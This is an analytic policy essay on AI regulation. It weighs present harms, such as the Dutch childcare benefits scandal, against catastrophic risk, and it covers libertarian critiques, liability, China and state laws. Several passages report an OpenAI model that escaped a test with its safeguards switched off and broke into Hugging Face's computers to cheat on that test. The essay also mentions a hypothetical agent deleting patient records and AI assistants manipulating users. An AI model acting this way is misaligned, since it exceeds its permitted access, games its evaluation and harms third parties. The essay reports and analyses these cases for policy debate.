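In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026), the political scientist Nicholas Grossman accepts that existential risk deserves "some attention" but argues that governments already have proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology. The Dutch affair supports his argument. Amnesty International recommended a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for fraud, a binding assessment before use, and a public register of government algorithms. Each measure addresses a specific step by which the authorities harmed people. Officials could also measure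 whether the rules worked by counting false accusations before and after, but they would have no comparable count for a rule meant to prevent extinction.

The victims of present harms are also many and varied. Scientific American earlier listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Grossman adds people whom chatbots encouraged to kill themselves, and patients whose claims the insurer UnitedHealth allegedly denied with the help of a very inaccurate model.

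Grossman's worst example is from 2026, when, Grossman writes, the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and as a result bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. That death toll is at least twice the state laws' threshold, but those laws govern the companies that build frontier models, not the armies that use them. AI's share of the blame is harder to establish than the number of deaths, because armies have also bombed schools by mistake without using AI.

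The remedy is also less certain here than in the Dutch affair. A rule requiring an officer to check every target might change little. Grossman also cites Israeli officers who said that AI target selection made them feel morally absolved when they killed civilians, and an officer who feels this way might approve whatever the software suggests. The argument from known remedies is strong for discrimination by a tax office, where removing an input and giving people reasons would fix much of the problem, but it is weaker where the remedy depends on the judgement of people who have learned to defer to a machine.

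### Whether forecasts can guide rules

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously and call it appropriate for AI companies to prioritize testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But they object to making superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), the sole focus of policy.

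Part of their objection is that people treat superintelligence as inevitable. Someone who assumes it is coming will ask how to align it, and will stop asking what kinds of AI a society wants and who should build them. This criticism is fair to Sam Altman, whom they quote as confident that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, but not to people who want to slow AI down, because they must already believe that people can choose to do so.

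Loi and colleagues also accuse forecasters of false precision. Estimates of the chance of extinction are based on expert opinion, because there are no past cases to count. Multiplying such an estimate by all future generations produces a number that outweighs even respect for human rights. Jones's calculation avoids this problem by leaving out future generations, but it still needs an estimate of the risk.

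Their deepest disagreement is about ethics. Loi and colleagues argue that a policy against extinction is not neutral, even though almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, because the calculations behind it favour whatever is easy to count and give too little weight to dignity and justice. They would instead treat basic rights as limits on what anyone may do. On this view, a tax office may not single out foreigners even if doing so recovers more money than it costs. This explains well why the Dutch parents deserved protection. But it does not clearly put present harms first, because people may also have a right not to have companies gamble with their lives, as Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of doing.

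In 2023, when the extinction statement was new, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made a more practical version of the argument. It said that the unknowns grow exponentially as people forecast further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around distant forecasts. It didn't object to near-term forecasts, so its argument has little force against planning for a danger expected within a year, such as the botnet that Amodei described in September 2026. Rules about catastrophe also don't always need a forecast. A law can require a company to test whether its model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and to withhold the model if it does. The regulator needs a reliable test, but doesn't need to know when or whether anyone will build superintelligence.

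### Who is responsible

The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. In Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he says the present dangers that "require urgent legislation" are fraud, the generation of child sexual abuse images, copyright violation and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He repeats the claims that apocalyptic talk distracts from these dangers and helps to sell AI, and also argues that such talk misdirects responsibility.

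The attack on Hugging Face is the main example. Journalists widely reported that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were switched off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have stopped it at any time if they had been paying attention. Newport, also a computer scientist, calls the experiments negligent in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He compares them to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

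Mitchell's account is an important correction, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour was harmless or ordinary. A company can be negligent because it failed to contain something that acts without instructions, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite even though the dog decided to bite. An off switch is also of little use if nobody notices when to press it, and monitoring will get harder as companies run more agents at once.

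The argument supports strict duties for developers, including secure test environments and liability for damage. Amodei and others who fear catastrophe want many of the same duties. The argument is less convincing as an explanation of why responsibility gets lost, because officials can use software to avoid responsibility whether or not anyone describes it as a mind. In the Netherlands, civil servants acted on scores they could not explain, and parents could not find out who had decided what. The program was fairly simple, and this happened years before the public argued about superintelligence.

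### Who has political power

The childcare affair hit people with low incomes and immigrant backgrounds hardest. The strict checks followed years of hardening attitudes to benefit fraud, fuelled by incidents such as a 2013 affair involving Bulgarians, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). Amnesty International reports that four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, but those responsible took years to acknowledge the scale of the affair. By contrast, US senators responded to Coxon's post within about two days.

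The Dutch parents eventually won the government's resignation and a recovery budget larger than many ministries could spend on a single programme. But compensation has not guaranteed rules to protect future victims. The State Commission Against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up after the affair, developed an inexpensive test in which public bodies spend four group sessions looking for unfair treatment in their own procedures. In May 2026 the home affairs minister ruled out making the test compulsory, although parliament had passed a motion asking every public service provider to use it, DutchNews (2026) reported.

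The minister's refusal supports the claim that people with little power need enforceable rights, because they can't count on politicians' attention. It gives only limited support to putting present harms first, because political weakness is also a reason to protect people from catastrophes. People who are not yet born have no vote, and a pandemic or a long power failure would probably be worst for those with the least money.

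### Whether the case depends on superintelligence being out of reach

Newport also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI because nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and simply enlarging the language models behind today's chatbots "won't be nearly enough". Newport dismisses the idea that models will design much better successors, calling it a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

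The age of an idea is weak evidence against it, and AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new AI systems. One reader replied to Newport that in early 2026 frontier models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of non-verbal reasoning, and that they had solved it by September. High scores on a test don't show that superintelligence is near, but such fast progress makes it hard to be confident that many key inventions are still missing. Some critics may also know too little about the systems they discuss. In February 2026, *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* in The Irish Times called critics' anxieties about power and jobs "fully justified" but their account of the technology "curiously uninformed".

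In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from October 2026, Ball relies on a looser factual premise, that the fears are fantasies. Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at a chance of more than 10%, and adds that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities, because the industry has set the terms of the debate. These are reasons to distrust an estimate or the person who offers it, but they don't show that the true probability is small.

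The case for putting present harms first doesn't depend on either premise. Grossman and AlgorithmWatch don't claim that superintelligence is impossible. Even if a company built it in five years, the Dutch tax office would still have been wrong to treat citizenship as a sign of fraud, and parents would still need a way to challenge the decision. Even Newport's call for government intervention is based mostly on the companies' recklessness, which he says could cause "cyber mayhem" without superintelligence.

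Putting present harms first is easier to defend if superintelligence is out of reach, because a government then loses little by ignoring it. People who think superintelligence might be possible, but would still put present harms first, have to explain what happens to the larger danger in the meantime.

### When the first case is the catastrophe

A government that waits for documented harm will act too late if the first instance is the catastrophe. The Dutch authorities used their model for about five years before the affair became public, and took until the end of 2025 to assess nearly all the claims. The delay was terrible for the families, but the government could still pay compensation and change its procedures. Neither would help much after the release of an engineered virus. Such dangers have persuaded some people on the left, where the argument from present harms has much of its support.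 In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

The objection is partly based on a misunderstanding, because rules about known harms can apply before anyone else is hurt. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, the Dutch State Commission concluded in 2026 that intervening afterwards is not enough, and recommended ending data-driven profiling of the kind that DUO, the student finance agency, once used. Such a ban would prevent the next case because officials already know what kind of harm to expect. The same reasoning applies to some catastrophes. Epidemics and cyberattacks have happened many times, so a government could require tests of AI systems for dangerous biological or hacking abilities without taking a position on superintelligence. But nobody has ever lost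 control of machines more capable than people, and a regulator could not learn what to look for from experience with discrimination or fraud.

Richards and colleagues reply that people would have warning. An AI system could not do without humans until machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories that keep it going. People would see this happening, as they would see governments giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction, and they could intervene at each of these "checkpoints". The argument is reasonable for an AI system that wants to replace humanity and survive. It is much weaker for a person who uses a model to make a virus, or for a system that causes a disaster without planning for its own survival, because neither would need an automated economy. Warning also helps only if governments can act on it quickly.

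The best reply to the objection therefore concerns institutions. Loi and colleagues want today's decisions to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which would then cooperate badly and be unable to deal with existential threats. They compare the plausibility of this path to collapse with that of collapse caused by misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that their claim that such risks are neglected needs empirical research. Richards and colleagues make a similar point about particular measures. For example, teaching people to resist AI-assisted scams would also make it harder for a more advanced system to manipulate them.

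Enforcing existing duties would build some of the capacity a government needs to deal with larger dangers. An agency needs the power to demand records, inspect a system and order a company to stop using it, whether the system rejects benefit claims or attacks computers. Its staff would also learn how companies respond to inspections. The United States might have to build this capacity from a low level. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the country's public-interest regulators "no longer function". If so, a new law on frontier AI would also lack enforcers.

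Technical skill would carry over less easily. Knowing how to compare how often a program rejects Dutch and foreign applicants does not qualify an inspector to judge whether a model could help someone design a virus. The skills overlap most in computer security, where ordinary precautions might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and probably least in biology. A government could reasonably begin by enforcing the duties it already has, but it would still need to hire biologists before the first disaster.

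## The case against new regulation on either ground

Many opponents of new AI law would also start by enforcing existing duties, but they would not add new ones. They argue that earlier predictions of technological doom failed and that the law already covers the real harms. They also think that licensing and testing rules protect large firms, delay useful inventions and make a country fall behind its rivals, above all China. Not all opponents accept every argument, since some reason from a general theory of government and others care mainly about staying ahead of rival countries.

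### Coercion and knowledge

The general argument against new regulation is libertarian. Libertarians think it is wrong to use force against people who have not violated anyone's rights. Because laws are backed by fines and prison, they think anyone who proposes a law has to justify it, and a programmer who has harmed nobody should not need permission to write a program. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this "permissionless innovation", which he says in the institute's *Weekend Interview* "is just about freedom". The alternative is the precautionary principle, which requires inventors to show in advance that their inventions are safe. Thierer calls this the "mother, may I" approach.

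Libertarians still want courts to punish fraud and make people pay for injuries they cause. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* summarises the government's role on this view as enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through "soft law", norms that the state does not directly enforce.

The argument about knowledge owes most to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of a technology's uses and failures is scattered among the people who use it, and much of it doesn't exist until they have tried the technology, so no government office can collect it beforehand. Officials also get the blame when they approve a product that kills people, but rarely when they delay one that would have saved lives, because nobody can name the people it would have saved. Libertarians therefore expect even honest and competent regulators to reject too many products.

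Steven Greenhut argues in Reason's *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026) that legislatures struggle to reform a motor vehicle department's computer system, so they cannot control systems that are "a mystery even to their creators". But if the creators don't understand their systems, they can't assure anyone that the systems are safe either. Regulators can also demand evidence about a product without understanding how it works. Drug agencies approve medicines based on trial results, sometimes when nobody fully knows why the medicine works. The argument that regulators know too little is more persuasive against rules that prescribe how to build a model or let officials decide which uses benefit society.

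The principle about coercion is also less decisive than it looks, because someone who exposes strangers to a risk of death without their consent may be violating their rights. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may prohibit some risky activities if they compensate those the ban disadvantages. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer's rule is to let experiments proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". Anyone who believes Amodei's warning of a hugely destructive botnet within 6 to 12 months could accept that rule and still want regulation, which means much of the disagreement is about the facts.

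### The optimists

Techno-optimists put less weight on rights and more on what AI could achieve. Their best-known statement is *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, which his venture capital firm, a16z, published in 2023. He described AI as a computer program, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". In *Something Big Is Happening in AI*, Frazier and Chilson (2026) likewise reject the idea that AI is a storm or an epidemic to wait out, and call it "a huge opportunity".

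The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 tested Andreessen's claim about control. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the claim still holds. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he points out that OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". After it got out, the model finished the task and reported its results. Kaplan is right that it showed no sign of wanting freedom, but it broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test, which its operators did not intend. People who fear loss of control mostly worry about this kind of behaviour.

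### Predictions that failed

Marc Hyden's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, published by the R Street Institute on 21 September 2026, begins with the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012. The failed predictions in James Lewis's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, are better examples because educated people believed them. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine. In the early 1970s, writers called a world population of 4 billion unsustainable, and it is now 8 billion. Lewis thinks frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, and that exaggerated fear leads to bad policy.

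This record is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, but it doesn't by itself make the danger negligible. If 50 comparable warnings have all failed, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will come true at 1 in 52, or about 2%. In Jones's calculation, a 1% risk of extinction justified spending a large share of national income on safety. It would take 998 failed warnings to bring the estimate down to 0.1%, the level at which Jones recommended spending nothing. The formula is crude. It assumes even odds before any evidence, which a sceptic could reasonably call far too high, and AI may have little in common with famine.

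The list also has a built-in bias, because a correct prediction of human extinction would have left nobody to review it. Some predictions failed partly because people acted on them. Lewis accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential threat and says that governments reduced it by dismantling weapons. Lewis also counts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions as a failure, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. The warning overestimated the deaths but was right that a pandemic could kill millions, and a government that ignored it would have been badly prepared.

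The case against new regulation is strongest for unemployment. On a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane said that people have feared permanent job losses from every major invention since the printing press, and that workers found other things to do each time. He was responding to a letter in which hundreds of economists and AI researchers urged policymakers to "act now". The US unemployment rate was 4.1%, and Cochrane thought governments could react to job losses if they appeared. The host, Ryan Bourne, mentioned an apparent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, which Cochrane called anecdotal. Even if the fall is real, waiting does limited harm because officials can see unemployment rising and pay benefits while they work out what to do, whereas they could not respond to an engineered virus in the same way.

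### Whether existing law is enough

The political writer Michael Lind relies least on forecasts. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), he argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He says there is no "one" AI, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. On this view, a single law for all of them would make little sense.

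Lind presents this as common ground between Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", and that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. But she added that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", so she and Trump agree on less than Lind suggests.

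Lind also doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because most successful examples of self-regulation come from industries that could do the public little harm. Hyden disagrees and calls self-regulation the "most obvious solution", but concedes that AI companies find it easier to agree on safety than to act in unison. Hyden suggests that this may be why some of their leaders want the government to step in, and offers no other way to stop one company from undercutting the rest.

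For ordinary harms, Lind's argument is strong. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the letter, and an employer who rejects women because of their sex breaks the law even if a program makes the choice. But people can sue over a decision only if they know how it was made, and the parents in the Dutch childcare affair often could not find out. A duty to tell people that software has assessed them would be new law, but it would mainly help them use existing law. Lind's phrase "with modifications" allows for such a duty.

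Liability works much less well for catastrophes than for ordinary harms. Suppose a firm is worth $100 billion and there is a 1% chance that its AI system causes a disaster. If it does, a court can make the firm pay at most $100 billion, even if the damage is far greater.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm to the public | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
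| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

In the first two rows the firm bears the whole expected cost, so it has good reason to be careful, but in the third it bears only a tenth. If a $3 billion precaution would remove the danger, the public would gain $10 billion, but the firm would save only $1 billion and so would lose money by taking it. When the possible damage exceeds $100 billion, the firm also has no financial reason to reduce the excess, because it can't lose more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for small firms, which have the least to lose and which lawmakers are most likely to exempt from safety rules.

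A legislature could make AI companies buy insurance, but insurers able to pay $1 trillion would be hard to find, and compulsory insurance is itself a new regulation. Criminal charges, which Khan mentions, could deter executives whose companies cannot pay. But prosecutors would usually have to prove that an executive broke a clear duty, and few such duties exist for the most advanced models unless a law creates them.

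This also answers a challenge from Cochrane. Before recommending regulation, economists are supposed to identify a market failure and show that the rule would fix it without causing something worse. Cochrane said nobody had done so for AI. The table describes a market failure, because the firm can impose $900 billion of losses on other people without paying for them. But the 1% is an assumption, and so is the idea that a regulator would choose the right precaution.

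### Small firms and delayed benefits

Cochrane worries most about a system like the one for medicines, in which regulators must approve a model before a company releases it. Chatbots are a means of communication, and Cochrane expects officials to censor them, beginning by asking a model who won the 2020 election. Amodei's plan to limit approval powers to four dangers would reduce the risk of censorship if later governments kept to the limits.

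Cochrane also expects approval rules to protect the largest companies from competition. Most of a company's compliance costs, such as hiring a lawyer and writing a report, don't depend on how many customers it has. The newsletter From the New World cites an estimate by the policy analyst Will Rinehart that one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $114,000, or 11% of revenue for a company with $1 million in sales and about 0.02% for one with $500 million.

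US officials aimed this rule at companies that train extremely powerful models or run very large computing clusters. Few companies with sales of $1 million do either, though the burden on a small firm would be serious if the rule applied to it. The newsletter also assumes dozens of such rules and tens of thousands of companies. An upper estimate for one rule cannot establish either number.

Direct evidence on how regulation affects innovation is less clear than either side suggests. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) describe the findings from the European Union's technology laws as mixed. They think the evidence is stronger that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. That supports the federal baseline that Marar (2026) wants in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* to replace 50 sets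 of state rules. But it is also a reason not to leave everything to the courts. A short, clear statute could cost a startup less than relying on liability law, under which it may not learn what reasonable care means until a jury decides.

The harm done by delaying useful technology may matter more than the expense of paperwork. Hyden warns that strict controls would hold back medicines. Kaplan points out that road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and says that self-driving vehicles could cut the toll by 80% to 90%, saving at least 800,000 lives a year if every country used them, though Kaplan expects the change to take decades. Cochrane recalls that Europe's rejection of genetically modified food helped keep vitamin-enriched rice from children in poor countries, and that vague fears shut off nuclear power for a generation. These examples are the sceptics' best evidence, because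 they show that excessive caution can also kill people.

Whether AI rules would have this effect depends on what they restrict. Kaplan says that scientists are already making faster progress with "merely the current early wave of AI systems". A limit on much stronger future models would let them keep using those tools, though it might delay discoveries that need better ones. Kaplan rejects a ban on superintelligence, but he wants independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

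### Trump's position

In May 2026 some Trump officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Trump took a different line after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. The next day he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). On 14 September he posted that AI risks were a "hoax", and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also called himself a sufficient guardrail.

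Lind quotes a 19 September post in which Trump promised to use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD" uses of AI. A week later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

Trump's tone softened after the midterm elections. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported. He and Xi Jinping agreed the same day to establish "minimum guardrails", according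 to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Trump's position changed less than these headlines suggest. He had already mentioned guardrails the day before the "hoax" post, and throughout the autumn he opposed anything that would slow the industry. He never said which guardrails he would accept, so the November interview is weak evidence that he would sign any particular law.

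Trump's position is not libertarian either. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain a US licence before giving customers there advanced American chips. Thierer opposes this kind of permission system, but Trump accepts it because it is meant to slow China.

### Competition with China

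Trump said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins." Hyden makes a similar argument against a bill from Senator Sanders that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator sets safety rules. Hyden writes that Chinese competitors would face no such limits and "would then easily surpass us".

The China argument counts against a rule only if the rule would slow American developers substantially. A long pause would do so. A law that stops a tax office from using citizenship to predict fraud would have no noticeable effect on who builds the best model, and neither would most rules about hiring software or deepfakes. The argument therefore gives little support to the sceptics' case against regulating ordinary harms.

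The argument also depends on China not restraining its own companies. Trump told CBS that China had no such restrictions, but Cochrane notes that its government already censors chatbots. Hyden cites a warning from China's top spy chief that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A summit speech is easy to give, and a government that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to ask the leading country to slow down. The party's fear of losing power is a more believable motive for restraint, but it may lead to more censorship instead of better tests for loss of control over AI.

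A slowdown is most dangerous when the American lead is small. In September Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot". If so, it could accept some delay and stay ahead, which weakens the argument against modest safety rules.

Finally, the argument assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. That assumption is reasonable if the main danger is a hostile government with better weapons. But an American lead protects people against loss of control only if American developers use the extra time to learn how to control what they build.

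## The case for regulating both, and what the laws do

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that governments don't have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe, and that recognising either kind of risk strengthens the case for regulating AI as a whole. They argue that a legislature is unlikely to pass strong rules while supporters disagree about why AI is dangerous, and that a politician who has never cared much about biased hiring software might support a broad bill out of fear of an engineered virus. They also expect a law on present harms to make later laws easier, because legislators could amend an existing statute instead of starting from nothing.

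### Remedies that serve both purposes

Tokson and colleagues' main example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to insult users. The same tests show how easily people can manipulate the model, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it contains. They make similar claims for liability, which gives companies a reason to test a product carefully before using it somewhere new, and for rules on the ownership and governance of AI laboratories, which could discourage a race to release unsafe models.

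Incident reports can also help reduce both ordinary and catastrophic risks. Suppose an AI agent, told to free up storage on a dentist's computer, deletes the patients' records. The harm is ordinary and small, but a report of it might lead engineers to a fault that would do far more damage in a system managing a power grid. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason.

These examples show only that one measure can serve both purposes. A law has to specify which dangers companies must look for, and a company that must test only for biological weapons has no legal duty to check whether its model treats men and women differently. Liability also becomes weaker as the damage grows, since a firm can't pay out more than it has.

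### How ordinary harms could add up

Most writing on existential risk describes one terrible event. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In that paper, Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts this decisive risk with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms, largely the ones that AI ethics researchers study, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

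*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the scenario that Kasirzadeh calls a perfect storm. In this scenario, AI assistants manipulate their users, attackers exploit weak digital security, surveillance spreads, trust erodes, the economy becomes unstable, and people lose rights. These problems gradually weaken the systems that hold a society together and eventually set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse.

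A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of a severe shock, such as a very long power failure, and a 0.1% chance of collapsing if the shock comes. The yearly chance of collapse is then 5% × 0.1%, or 0.005%. If years of fraud, unemployment and mistrust raise the chance of collapsing after a shock to 2%, the yearly chance of collapse becomes 0.1%, which is twenty times higher, even though shocks are no more common and no single harm was close to catastrophic.

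The scenario's weak point is its assumption that nobody intervenes. Jedlička objects that it contains only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People strike, sue, vote and refuse to use products they dislike. This is a good reason to think accumulation is less likely than the scenario suggests, but not to dismiss it, because opposition can come late, as it did in the Netherlands. Jedlička also thinks conflict over AI, set off by the mere expectation of very powerful systems, could be among the worst disruptions.

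The argument that ordinary harms leave society more vulnerable to collapse supports action on some of those harms much more than on others. Insecure software and mass fraud plausibly make a country less able to cope with a shock. Biased screening of job applicants seems less likely to do so, except on a huge scale. A government that acted only on this ground would rank harms by how much they weaken society. It might then give low priority to parents wrongly accused of benefit fraud, who deserve protection whether or not their treatment makes collapse more likely.

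### Resilience

Resilience is a society's ability to absorb damage and recover. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Their title refers to a chart whose two axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the time organisations need to change.

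Many AI chief executives take the technology seriously but not the bottlenecks, and expect a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe. Others recognize the bottlenecks but want to keep existing institutions as they are, so they resist even useful changes such as safer self-driving cars. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and think few others do. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, so they have never thought its effects would be small.

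They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, governments can't rely on making each model well behaved or on keeping models away from dangerous people, and have to prepare for some attacks to succeed. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and practises working on paper will lose fewer patients to ransomware, whether the attacker is a criminal gang or an AI system acting on its own, so its managers don't have to decide which is more likely.

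Resilience may be getting worse in some places. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is quickly becoming part of the core operation of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

Resilience can't help after extinction or a permanent loss of control, because people can't recover from either. Better backups and faster vaccine production could stop some disasters from growing that large, but they would do little against an AI system that kept adapting to whatever people did. They also wouldn't have helped the Dutch parents, who needed an explanation and a fair appeal. The argument for resilience works best for cyberattacks, epidemics and large-scale fraud, where the same preparations help whether the damage is ordinary or catastrophic.

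### Where the two aims compete

Companies routinely manage small, likely risks and large, unlikely ones at the same time. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) give the example of a chemical manufacturer that guards against spills while preparing for long-term changes that could end its business. They propose that governments chart each AI risk by likelihood and impact, and match their effort to the size of the risk. A government might decide to tolerate the risk of extinction for now, but it would have to say so and give its reasons.

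Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that addressing both kinds of risk is harder if attention is scarce, and a regulator's staff is certainly limited. Sharing staff makes it cheaper to address both, but a regulator with a small enough budget still has to choose between them. Suppose any agency needs 20 people to handle reports and enforce orders, and the two kinds of risk require 40 specialists in discrimination and 40 in biology and computer security. Two separate agencies would need 120 people, and a joint one would need 100. If the legislature pays for only 60, the joint agency can hire just 40 of the 80 specialists.

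Some remedies also conflict directly. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can examine it for bias, and small firms can build on it without depending on a few large companies. But nobody can recall the weights if the model later proves useful for making weapons. Tokson and colleagues argue that laws on present harms might deter open-source development, and they see this as an advantage because such development is hard to regulate. Someone worried mainly about the concentrated power of large companies, one of the present harms that Gebru and colleagues listed, would see it as a drawback. Disclosing a model's design creates a similar conflict, because it lets critics examine the design but could also help a hostile state copy it.

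A political bargain can create a conflict even where the remedies are compatible. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from 2026, combined rules for frontier AI with three years of preemption, during which federal law would override state law. The preemption clause focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that the preemption would make it do more harm than good. The clause might have overridden a state law that required developers to test general-purpose models for bias.

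Most measures don't conflict in this way. For example, a duty to tell job applicants that software has assessed them doesn't interfere with a duty to protect a model's weights.

### California and New York

American states have acted on both kinds of risk, but mostly in separate laws. Most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a response to the dilemma of whether to act early or wait. The law requires companies to disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

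The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is only part of the definition. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the deaths, serious injuries or property damage must arise from a single incident, to which a frontier model contributes materially in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
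- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude a lot. Ransomware that criminals wrote with a model could close forty hospitals and kill more than 50 people, but the attack would probably not count if the criminals directed the model throughout. Accumulative risk falls outside the definition because it involves no single incident. The legislature also excluded lawful federal government activity, which includes most military uses.

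The number of victims changed during drafting. In July 2025, an analysis for the California State Assembly put it at more than 100 deaths, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act also used 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). There is no obvious reason to prefer 50 to 100. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but it is not required to review the number of victims.

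The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger. It gives officials no power to stop a release. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue is 0.01% of that revenue.

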